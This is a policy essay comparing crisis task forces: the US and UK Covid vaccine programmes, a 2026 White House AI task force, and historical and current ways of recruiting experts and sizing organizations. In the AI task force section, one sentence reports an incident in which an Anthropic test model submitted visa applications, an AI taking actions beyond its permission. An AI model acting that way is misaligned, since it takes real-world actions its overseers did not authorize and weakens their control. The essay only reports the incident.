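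Slaoui's team looked for existing vaccine candidates with promising early data that could enter large trials between July and November 2020. Each company also had to show that it could reliably make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The team wanted a mix of platforms, which are general methods of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new disease. They chose six candidates on three platforms.

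| Platform | Candidate | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | Pfizer/BioNTech | In use from December 2020 |
| Messenger RNA | Moderna | In use from December 2020 |
| Harmless carrier virus | Janssen | Emergency authorization in February 2021 |
| Harmless carrier virus | AstraZeneca | Never authorized |
| Purified protein | Novavax | Emergency authorization in July 2022 |
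| Purified protein | Sanofi/GSK | Never authorized |

The mix of platforms mattered because two candidates on one platform may well fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the six candidates has a 40% chance of working. If they all succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95%. If the two on each of the three platforms always succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If all six were on one platform and always succeeded or failed together, it would be 40%.

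### Overlapping trials and early manufacturing

Developers normally test a vaccine in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety, usually in fewer than 100 people. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred, and phase 3 measures how well the vaccine works in a much larger group. Companies tend to wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next, partly because the later phases cost the most.

The trial phases overlapped under Warp Speed. By January 2021 five companies had started phase 3, all before finishing phase 1. One company told GAO that it usually spent six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but took three weeks for Covid. All six companies still collected early safety and immune-response data from a small number of volunteers before moving to large trials. Much of the time saved therefore came from cutting the wait between tests.

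Some shortcuts had drawbacks. At least half the companies began testing on people before completing certain animal studies, and relied on data from earlier vaccines on the same platform or ran the studies in parallel. One company did not take the time to find the lowest effective dose, and acknowledged that it might be using more vaccine per person than necessary. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, authorized the first two vaccines for emergency use based on a median of two months of follow-up data from volunteers, whereas a full licence typically requires at least six months of safety data.

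The government also paid for large-scale manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Suppose the first doses of a vaccine cost $1 billion to make, the vaccine has a 40% chance of working, and starting early would make it available four months sooner. Starting early then has a 60% chance of wasting the $1 billion, an expected loss of $600 million, and a 40% chance of gaining four months. It is worthwhile if the four months are worth more than $1.5 billion ($600 million divided by 0.4), which is less than the American economy was losing every week in 2020.

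Pfizer, by contrast, paid for its own trials and factories, and the government promised $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses if the FDA authorized them. A promise like this costs the government nothing if the vaccine fails, but only a company with plenty of cash can wait for the money. Moderna had never brought a product to market and needed payment along the way.

### Contracts, supplies and results

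By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion to vaccines, $8.8 billion of it through "other transaction agreements", contracts that most federal purchasing rules do not cover. In *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Amanda Arnold notes that the guide to these agreements has 53 pages, compared with 1,988 for the main federal purchasing regulation. She thinks the agreements were probably the right choice in the emergency, but warns that they left limited information about how the money was spent, especially when a third party managed the work, and gave losing bidders little chance to object.

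Many of the operation's other decisions were small. The two departments gave 18 supply contracts priority under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move its own orders ahead of other customers'. The State Department sped up visas for engineers who had to install foreign equipment. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw building work at factories, and Warp Speed asked the Pentagon to lend 16 people as quality inspectors at two plants. In normal times each of these would have been a separate request to a different agency. One factory was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week, so a delay in any of these decisions could easily have held up production.

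Americans received the first doses on 14 December 2020, ahead of the January target and less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. Both vaccines were about 95% effective in trials. Reaching the target of 300 million doses took longer. Companies had released 63.7 million by 31 January 2021, about a fifth of the target, and total deliveries did not pass 300 million until around the end of April.

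Some of the money produced no usable vaccine. Emergent BioSolutions, one of the operation's manufacturing partners, ruined up to 15 million doses of Janssen's vaccine at its Baltimore plant in early 2021 through a mix-up with AstraZeneca's ingredients.

Delivery was even weaker at first. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then. State and local health departments had to organize most of the injections, but Congress did not give them substantial money for this until the last days of December. Warp Speed could not get thousands of trained local staff by signing a contract.

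### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, became its chair in May. She reported directly to the prime minister but worked within the business department, according to the UK government's *UK Vaccine Taskforce 2020* (2020). Her steering group combined outside experts with senior civil servants.

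The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* lists three objectives for the taskforce: to secure promising vaccines for the British population, to provide for international distribution, and to strengthen Britain's capacity to develop and make vaccines. The first was the most urgent and the easiest to measure.

Clive Dix, Bingham's deputy and later her successor as head of the taskforce, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the team came together within weeks. It began with around 200 candidate vaccines, using a data company's list of all those in development, and chose several types so that they would not all share the same risks. A panel of ministers, including one from the Treasury, approved the purchases, so deals did not have to pass through each department in turn.

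The National Audit Office reported that by 8 December 2020 the taskforce had signed contracts for five vaccines, covering up to 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. Officials ordered about four doses for every person in the country because they expected some of the vaccines to fail. About £900 million of the cost was up-front payments that the government could not recover if a vaccine failed. The auditors put the total expected cost of buying, making and delivering vaccines at up to £11.7 billion.

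Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, before any other European country. Hallett's *Module 4 Report* (2026) is the Covid inquiry's report on vaccines and treatments. Her *Module 4 Chair's Statement* calls the vaccines one of the success stories of the pandemic and praises the taskforce. It cites a study which estimated that, among people aged 25 or older, vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and over 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. The taskforce cannot be credited with all of those lives, because Britain would have obtained some vaccine without it.

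The taskforce made less progress on manufacturing. A slide prepared for the cabinet secretary on 16 April 2020, which counsel showed at a UK Covid-19 Inquiry hearing, was headed "We do not have sufficient vaccine manufacturing capacity." Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) cited Dix's evidence that the government later failed to broker a deal for GSK to make Covid vaccines in Britain, and that plans for a national vaccine manufacturing centre also failed. The government had first funded the centre in 2018, and sold it in 2022 before it opened. A vaccine factory needs trained staff and steady orders for years after the emergency, which a temporary buyer cannot promise.

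Fast contracts also moved some of the risk to the public. Manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits, and the government agreed to cover their liability. People injured by a vaccine could claim from an existing payment scheme, but it paid only those who were at least 60% disabled. Newswav's *Covid inquiry* reports that Hallett wants to scrap that threshold because people with serious injuries who fall below it get nothing. A future taskforce could settle compensation when it signs the contracts.

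### How much did the task forces cause?

Much of the work was already done when the US and British vaccine taskforces started. Researchers had spent decades on messenger RNA, on the fatty particles that carry it into cells and on ways to stabilize the virus's spike protein. Moderna gave its first volunteer an injection on 16 March 2020, two months before the US government announced Warp Speed. Oxford and BioNTech both began human trials in late April, within days of the British taskforce's launch.

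Hallett lists several causes of Britain's success besides the taskforces, including earlier research on vaccine platforms, strong clinical research, existing networks of scientists, the government's willingness to pay before it had results, and the regulator's new approach to authorization. The last two are hard to separate from a taskforce, which needs a treasury willing to lose money and a regulator willing to read data as it arrives. But a government could have both without setting up a new body.

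Pfizer took no US government money to develop its vaccine, which suggests that at least one vaccine would have arrived at about the same time without the task forces. They probably had more effect on the number of doses and on how soon each country got them.

The European Union had access to the same science and several of the same vaccines as Britain and the United States, but it negotiated its contracts more slowly. By the end of March 2021, Britain had given about 50 doses per 100 people and the United States about 45, while the EU had given fewer than 20. The EU's regulator authorized Pfizer's vaccine only nineteen days after Britain's did, too short a delay to explain the gap.

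Even so, the gap overstates what the task forces achieved. The EU's 27 countries had to agree on a strategy, and AstraZeneca delivered far less to the EU than planned. The United States kept almost all the vaccine made there for its own use in those months, so part of its lead came from getting doses first rather than from extra production. Israel had given more than 100 doses per 100 people by then without a comparable programme to develop or manufacture vaccines. It paid early, promised Pfizer data on the results and had an efficient health service.

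The evidence as a whole suggests that the task forces got many millions of people vaccinated weeks or months earlier. That was well worth the cost in a pandemic. It is a smaller claim than the common one that they cut vaccine development from ten years to one.

### Which problems suit a task force

Covid vaccines were a good fit for three reasons. Everyone could agree on what the product was and test whether it worked. Several companies could make it. And money was a constraint, because without it companies would not have built so much capacity before they had results.

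The search for treatments suited a task force less well. A lawyer for Clinically Vulnerable Families told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that treatments had been the "poor relation" of vaccines, which had the highest priority, independence and funding. The complaint is fair for new drugs for people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccination. But a task force with billions to spend on manufacturing would have added little to the success of dexamethasone, the most important treatment of the pandemic. This cheap steroid already existed, but doctors lacked evidence that it helped until British researchers tested it in RECOVERY, a large trial in ordinary hospitals. By March 2021 the drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide.

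Task forces are less suited to problems that depend on public behaviour. England's Test and Trace service had a very large budget, but it also needed infected people to stay at home. Similarly, supplying more vaccine did not win over people who distrusted the authorities, and uptake was lower in poorer areas and some ethnic minority communities. Raising uptake in these groups takes long-standing relationships with local organisations, which a new body does not have.

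A task force is also a poor way to settle a conflict of values, such as how much schooling to give up to protect the elderly. Bingham could compare two vaccines by their trial data and delivery dates, but nobody could have weighed school closures against deaths that way, and the people affected would not have accepted her right to decide.

Arnold argues in Issues in Science and Technology that Warp Speed may have been lucky that the science was ready, and that the same approach could disappoint in a crisis where it isn't. The operation also bypassed the body that Congress had created to coordinate the federal response to biological threats. One senior defence official she interviewed thought decisions were faster because health experts were not in charge. That may be right, but managers can choose among existing candidates much more easily than they can decide what to research.

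### The White House Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced an AI task force on 4 October 2026. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because the administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. Five days earlier, the White House had published an executive order and an accord with the industry. Vice President JD Vance used that occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

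In the accord, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding", which presumably means a company could break it without legal consequences.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (the main consumer protection agency); Scott Kupor; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members. The force plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure companies and AI developers, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director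 Jay Clayton* (2026).

The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day window that closes around 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Its three subjects are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

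| Choice | Operation Warp Speed | UK Vaccine Taskforce | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 300 million doses, the first by January 2021 | Enough vaccine for the population, plus two broader aims | Advise how government should handle AI |
| Leader | Two, for science and logistics | One chair, reporting to the prime minister | One chair and three other leaders, all with other jobs |
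| Money | About $13 billion committed by the end of 2020 | £2.9 billion for five vaccines by December 2020 | No dedicated fund announced |
| Contracts | Flexible agreements outside most purchasing rules | Quick approval by a panel of ministers | Little to buy so far |
| Clearance | Emergency authorization, priority for supplies | Regulator reviewed data as it arrived | Direct access to senior officials, but no new rules |
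| End | Health department took over in 2021 | September 2022 | 120-day window |

By these standards, the force looks more like a commission of inquiry than like Warp Speed. That is not necessarily a mistake, because nobody has yet defined a product that would make AI safe, and a government that is unsure what to do may sensibly spend four months finding out. Commissions often drag on, so the deadline should help. But someone will then need to turn the force's advice into decisions, and the advice could easily be left waiting, along with other proposals, for Congress or the president to act.

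Bingham and Slaoui worked on vaccines almost full time, while Clayton also oversees the American intelligence agencies. He is well placed to get information and reach the president, but he will have less time to follow up on details.

One part of the work does suit a task force. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. This is a definable product with a goal the leaders could measure, such as ensuring that by February all six signatories can report an incident within 24 hours. The leaders already have a test case in the first incident they dealt with, which Stan reports involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week they told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

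### Supporters, doubts and the Justice Department

Clayton called the first meeting "very good". Vinh Nguyen, a more independent supporter, was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He thinks the case for the task force is clear and that self-regulation can work if the government takes part. He expects Clayton to let the companies form a self-regulatory organization, a private body that sets standards for its own industry. Clayton oversaw one such body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

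Nguyen attaches serious conditions to his support. He predicts that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and judge their own compliance, so he wants a national laboratory or similar body to help choose what to measure. He also wants public interest groups and businesses that use AI to join as members. He notes that the financial regulator has public-interest directors on its board and thousands of members. A body with six members would find it much harder to discipline one of them. Finally, he wants agreed procedures for notifying the government of major incidents.

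The accord gives the government no legal power to stop a model, so the task force could learn of a dangerous model and still have to rely on persuasion or another agency's powers. The AI Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act outline would both provide that power.

In November the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House task force. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* that it will also absorb the unit that sues states over their AI laws. On 3 December the department announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026).

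The new task force makes the administration's warnings somewhat more credible, because prosecutors can bring cases under existing law. It may also make Michael's reporting system harder to build, because companies will hesitate to report to a body with close links to prosecutors, the problem that Hersman's firewalls were meant to solve. The guidance could help if it clearly gives credit to companies that report quickly, since prosecutors commonly treat companies more leniently when they come forward. Otherwise company lawyers will probably want to review each report before it goes out, which will delay the early warnings.

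## Bringing in outside experts quickly

The vaccine task forces relied on drug industry experts whom neither government employed. Most emergencies create a similar need, but ordinary hiring is slow. The US government takes about 100 days on average to fill a job, and in early 2025 a top-secret clearance commonly took around eight months more.

Three sets of rules cause much of the delay. Competitive hiring rules make an agency advertise a job and rank the applicants, which stops ministers from handing jobs to their friends. Pay scales limit what the agency can offer. The main American scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while AI companies pay senior researchers several times that. Security clearance rules require investigators to check a person's finances, travel and foreign contacts. A recruit might wait 340 days if these steps run one after another, but only 100 if the agency lets her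 start on unclassified work while investigators check her background.

| Way round | What it avoids | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment: an employer lends someone | Pay scales, usually open competition | The person still has ties to the employer |
| Special hiring authority | Some competition or pay rules | Clearance takes as long as before |
| Reserve list | The search, and sometimes haggling over terms | The list may lack the expertise needed |
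| Advisory group | Employment altogether | Members work part time and cannot make decisions |
| Contractors | Pay and staffing limits | High prices, and the knowledge leaves with them |
| Temporary military commission | Civil service hiring | Suits only a few people |

Contractors are often the fastest experts to bring in, because a consulting firm can send a whole team within days. In early 2021 England's Test and Trace service was still using about 2,500 consultants at an average of about £1,100 a day each, or about £2.75 million per working day in total.

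### Lists drawn up beforehand

In 1938, Alastair Denniston, the head of Britain's codebreaking agency, began asking contacts at Oxford and Cambridge for the names of "men of the professor type". The Treasury agreed that, if war came, he could hire 56 senior people at £600 a year and 30 women with at least two foreign languages at £3 a week. Some of the academics took a short course in codes while they still had their university jobs.

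Denniston started calling people up in the last days of August 1939. The mathematician Alan Turing reported to Bletchley Park, the agency's wartime base, on 4 September, the day after Britain declared war. By January 1940 the codebreakers were reading some wartime messages in Enigma, the main German cipher. They could not have done this so quickly without the help of Polish mathematicians, who had broken earlier versions and shared their methods in July 1939.

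Much of the later recruitment also went through friends and former students. This was fast, but it favoured people from a few colleges and relied on personal acquaintance instead of thorough vetting. Such vetting might not have helped much, since John Cairncross, who passed documents from Bletchley to the Soviet Union, was a career civil servant and had been private secretary to Maurice Hankey.

The experts were soon short of ordinary staff. In October 1941 Turing and three colleagues wrote directly to Churchill that a lack of clerks and typists was holding up their work. Churchill ordered his staff to give them what they needed as an extreme priority.

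Britain's nearest modern equivalent to Denniston's list is the register of experts for SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. Hallett recommended a register covering all four nations, with regular open calls for applications. The UK government replied that the Government Office for Science already keeps one and would improve its selection process during 2026. People on the register receive a document in advance that covers their role, media contact and personal security. The office has not yet decided when to compensate universities and companies whose staff spend long periods on SAGE. It plans to update its terms by 2027.

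The office is wary of making the register too big. If 50 possible emergencies each needed 20 specialists, it would have to keep track of as many as 1,000 people, most of whom it would never call. It also says the range of possible emergencies is too wide to rely on the register alone, so it keeps a faster process for finding other experts during a crisis. Denniston had an easier task because he knew which country Britain would probably fight and roughly what skills he would need. His recruits also left their jobs to work for him, whereas scientists on SAGE mostly keep theirs, so the register provides advice but few extra staff.

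### Executives on a dollar a year

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its government employed few people who knew how to run a factory. Many executives offered to work for free, but federal law generally barred agencies from accepting unpaid labour, so the executives took a salary of one dollar a year while their companies kept paying them. In *A “Dollar-a-Year Man” in Government*, Cuff (1967) studied George Peek, a farm-machinery executive who joined the War Industries Board, and concluded that business and government had each learned from the other.

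The government recruited executives to the War Industries Board faster than it gave them authority. The board began work in July 1917, but its chairman had no clear power to settle disputes over supplies until President Wilson granted it in March 1918, eight months before the war ended.

Some of the first business advisers sat on committees that recommended purchases from their own industries. In August 1917 Congress made it a crime for an adviser to promote a government contract in which he had a financial interest.

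Critics made the same argument in the Second World War, and a Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman attacked the dollar-a-year system in January 1942. Critics pointed out that companies whose executives served in the defence agencies had received contracts worth billions of dollars. But those companies were among the country's largest manufacturers and would have won many of the contracts anyway.

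The committee argued more convincingly that a man who expects to return to his company may honestly judge a problem as the company does. In March 1942 Robert Guthrie, an official at the new War Production Board, resigned and accused dollar-a-year men of delaying the conversion of civilian factories to war work. A rule about contracts would not have prevented such a delay, which let companies keep selling to their usual customers.

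Time reported that Donald Nelson, who ran the board, argued that the executives' talents were essential to war production. He could not match their salaries. He kept them on but barred them from decisions that directly affected their own companies. Truman disliked the arrangement but did not try to end it. It was probably a reasonable bargain. The government wanted more steel and the steel companies wanted to sell it, so their interests mostly agreed once the factories had converted.

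### Britain's AI researchers

In June 2023 the UK Government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair a new AI taskforce. It modelled the body on the Vaccine Taskforce and gave it an initial £100 million and delegated authority. Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

At the time, only one of the science department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a researcher in frontier AI (the most advanced models). He had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had over 50 years of experience between them.

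The taskforce used several of the routes in the table at once. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and the two founders of a non-profit came on secondment. Outside organizations, including the group now called METR, took on some of the testing. The advisory board included leading AI scientists and the director of GCHQ, the successor to Denniston's agency. Hogarth brought in Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, to get things done within government.

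Hogarth (2023) put the Frontier AI Taskforce's combined experience at 150 years by the end of October. Combined experience is a flattering measure, since five people with ten years each have 50 between them, and it doesn't show what they achieved. The Taskforce admitted that its hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join, because of the pay and prestige that companies offered.

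The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and later the AI Security Institute. According to the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*, it took on 23 more researchers after October. By the time of the report, after almost eight months in operation, it had begun testing advanced models before their release. It therefore took about eleven weeks to assemble a first team and most of a year to start its most important work. It controlled its own budget from the start but depended on AI companies to let it test their models.

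By 2025 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. In an early 2026 job advert, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, it called itself the world's largest and best-funded team studying advanced AI risks. Its 2025 adverts offered researchers between £65,000 and £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for the industry.

The AI Security Institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to staff pensions, according to a copy of the job advert on ResumeGeni. However, much of the pay is a technical allowance on top of base salary. A researcher on £65,000 in 2025 had a base salary of £35,720, so the contribution was about £10,300, or 16% of total pay. The institute also offers things that companies may not, such as freedom to do research without pressure to build a product.

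The institute announces how many people join, so its turnover is hard to judge from outside. If it has 100 researchers who stay two years on average, it has to replace about 50 a year to stay the same size.

Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has had more visible trouble. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the center still had no permanent leader in November.

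### Rebuilding in Washington

The Trump administration pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of the federal government in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). That December it launched the US Tech Force to recruit 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, handles applications and offers candidates to the departments.

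FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that OPM began offering candidates around April and that by May the government had hired roughly 200 people, only 10 of whom had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November. At the pace since June, the programme would reach 1,000 around May 2027, some seventeen months after its launch.

The May figures suggest that the bottleneck came after selection. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that onboarding takes too long. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote in a post that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and was temporarily put on leave for it. Kupor, who directs OPM and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, said the programme was "going really well".

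So far the Tech Force has supplied one recruit for every 40 technologists who left. The departed technologists did many different jobs, so the government may not need to replace them all, but some knew old systems that a newcomer will take months to learn. The losses also affect how agencies use AI. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that an Agriculture Department official thought the department no longer had the staff to keep people checking its AI systems.

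Two-year terms make it easier to attract people, but an engineer may leave soon after becoming useful. A House bill would help keep technology fellows by giving them a faster path to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). The Pentagon and OPM have started a separate scheme, War Force, to recruit hundreds more engineers (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*).

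The Army found a much quicker way to bring in a few senior people. In June 2025 it made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. They kept their civilian jobs and were each to serve about 120 hours a year. Together that is roughly a quarter of one full-time job, so they can offer advice and contacts but little labour. By contrast, William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, worked full time on war production when the Army made him a lieutenant general in January 1942.

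### When the experts work for the companies

The Tech Force is also recruiting more than 100 managers from companies including OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and Palantir. These managers can take unpaid leave and remain employees of their companies. This raises a legal problem because federal law has banned outside pay for government work since 1917, and technology companies pay people partly in shares that they receive over several years. Kupor (2026) argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that almost anyone worth recruiting would have to give up such shares or rearrange them.

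On 19 January 2026, OPM asked the Justice Department whether recruits could keep receiving shares awarded before they joined the government, and it had an informal answer by 4 February. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), published in March, concludes that they generally can, because the shares reward earlier work. The lawyers weighed six factors, including how much business the company that awarded them does with the agency and whether the recruit could influence the government on the company's behalf.

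The opinion rests on assumptions that may not hold for AI. At OPM's request, the lawyers assumed that recruits would stay out of any matter affecting their own company. They considered a large, publicly traded company with varied customers, and young employees who would not make policy. They left out start-ups, whose shares may work differently. But an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the ruling would probably apply mainly to the managers. OpenAI was also privately held at the time. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, said that advising on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" in that administration.

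Kupor has promised further limits, including keeping recruits from the private sector out of purchasing decisions, according to Fortune (2026). That would deal with the contracts that worried Congress in 1917, but AI oversight raises a wider problem. An expert on leave from one of the six companies that signed the White House accord could have a conflict of interest even when a decision isn't specifically about her employer. A testing standard affects all six companies, and restricting a rival's model may send customers to her employer. She would have to withdraw from most of the work the government wanted her to do.

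The interests of government and companies are also further apart than they were in 1942. A government overseeing AI may need to delay or stop the release of a profitable model, and an expert who will return to the company that made the model has a reason to hesitate.

Excluding everyone with industry experience would leave few people who know how the most advanced models work. A better compromise is to let people on leave from AI companies build tools and tests, and have permanent officials with no shares in those companies interpret the results and decide what to do. The government would have to pay those officials well enough to keep them. Raising the pay of 100 researchers by £50,000 each would cost £5 million a year, less than Test and Trace spent on consultants in two days.

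People who leave a company for good have weaker ties to it, but they may still own its shares or hope to go back. Britain's AI taskforce applied the science department's normal conflict-of-interest policy to its appointments. When people left the taskforce, it applied the civil service's usual rules on outside jobs.

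## Choosing the size and shape of a crisis organization

Once a government has recruited its experts, they have to spend part of their working time keeping up with one another instead of doing the task. This coordination overhead tends to grow faster than the staff does, so doubling the staff rarely doubles the output.

### Counting the pairs

A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Five people form 10 pairs, 20 people form 190, and 100 people form 4,950.

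Suppose that everybody works 40 hours a week and needs half an hour with each colleague to stay aligned.

| Staff | Possible pairs | Hours each person spends coordinating | Total hours left for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 190 |
| 10 | 45 | 4.5 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 19.5 | 820 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 39.5 | 40 |

Doubling the staff from 10 people to 20 adds 72% to the useful hours, but doubling it again to 40 adds only 34%. With 80 people, almost no useful hours are left. Real organizations don't reach that point, because people stop trying to keep up with everyone. Two people who need to talk may then never do so.

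A hierarchy limits who has to talk to whom. Span of control is the number of people who report directly to one supervisor. With a span of five, a hierarchy of four levels has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125, or 156 people. They could form 12,090 pairs, but there are only 155 reporting lines. If the five people under each supervisor also talk among themselves, the total rises to 465 pairs.

The drawback is that messages have further to travel. A message from the bottom goes through three handovers to reach the top. If each handover takes four hours and loses a tenth of the important information, the leader gets about 73% of that information, twelve hours late. A message between two front-line workers in different branches may need six handovers, unless they are allowed to phone each other.

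Wider spans of control shorten the chain of command. If each supervisor has 12 subordinates, three levels hold 157 people, and a message passes from top to bottom in two handovers. But if each subordinate takes up three hours of a supervisor's week, 12 take up 36 hours, while five take up 15. The right span therefore depends on how much help subordinates need.

### Solving routine problems low down

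Teaching every official to handle every problem would be too expensive. In the model in Garicano's (2000) *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, front-line workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialists, who may pass the hardest ones up again. Each referral takes a specialist's time, even if the specialist doesn't know the answer.

The number of workers one specialist can support is

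span = specialist's time / (referrals per worker × time per referral).

Suppose that each official receives 40 cases a week, a referral takes half an hour, and the specialist works 40 hours.

| Share of cases an official can settle alone | Referrals per official each week | Officials one specialist can support |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 20 |
| 80% | 8 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 4 |

A crisis can move an office from the second row to the third in a few days, because many of the cases are new. Ten officials then send 200 referrals a week to a specialist who can take 80, and hiring more officials makes the queue longer. The office needs more specialists, or more rules that officials can apply themselves. Asking for a short written summary with each referral also helps. If the summary halves the specialist's time per referral, the specialist can support twice as many officials.

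The model assumes that officials know when a problem is beyond them. This assumption can fail badly in an epidemic, since the first cases of a new disease may look like ordinary pneumonia and never reach a specialist. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical work has confirmed many of the theory's main implications. However, economists have mostly applied the theory to firms, wages and trade, so the case for using it in emergencies rests more on its logic than on direct tests.

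### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his example, three programmers have four months to finish a job, and after two months they have done only a quarter of it. If the rest also takes twice as long as planned, 18 person-months of work remain. The manager needs nine people to finish in the two months left, so he wants to add six to the original three.

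The newcomers have to learn the job from the people who are doing it. The team must also redivide the work from three parts into nine, which wastes some of what was finished, and then test how the parts fit together. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes Brooks's prediction that the enlarged team would deliver a worse product, and deliver it later, than the original three would have.

Fred Brooks called his law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*. Whether extra staff help can depend on how long the crisis lasts. Suppose ten officials settle 50 cases a week and ten recruits join them. For four weeks the recruits settle nothing and take up half of their colleagues' time, so output falls to 25 cases a week. After that, the twenty settle 90 a week rather than 100 because of coordination overhead.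 Six and a half weeks after the recruits join, the office has settled as many cases as it would have without them. The recruits would therefore reduce the total from 300 cases to 280 in a six-week emergency, but raise it from 600 to 820 in a twelve-week one.

Learning time matters most in this calculation. Britain's new asylum caseworkers, for example, learn the job too slowly to help during a short surge. People trained beforehand can start helping within hours.

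The law also applies less when newcomers can work separately. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, explains that the benefit of dividing the work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, while the effort of coordinating them grows with the square of that number. The entry qualifies this by pointing to open-source software, where many volunteers contribute without consulting all the others.

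### A test with teams of up to 32 people

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) measured these effects on crisis mapping, in which volunteers read messages from a disaster area and plot the damage on a map for relief agencies. This resembles some of the work of a crisis centre. The experiment used 1,567 tweets about Typhoon Pablo, which struck the Philippines in December 2012.

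The researchers recruited people from an online marketplace for small jobs, gave them a short tutorial and randomly assigned them to 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each team had an hour. Members could open chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organize themselves. Pay depended on how long a person was active and how well the team did. The researchers scored each map from 0 to 1 against a checked list of 49 events, penalizing missed events and false ones.

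People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone, even though idleness cut their pay. A team of 32 therefore supplied about as much effort as 22 independent workers. Members of the largest teams also chose easier work, spending about half as much time classifying events, which takes some thought, and more time discarding irrelevant tweets. In earlier research cited in *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, members of scattered teams of up to nine likewise took part more actively than members of larger ones.

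Even so, the larger teams made better maps on average. Each additional hour of work seemed to add less than the one before, though the data were not conclusive. Many members of the larger teams complained that they had too many people to coordinate and said, wrongly, that a smaller team would have done better.

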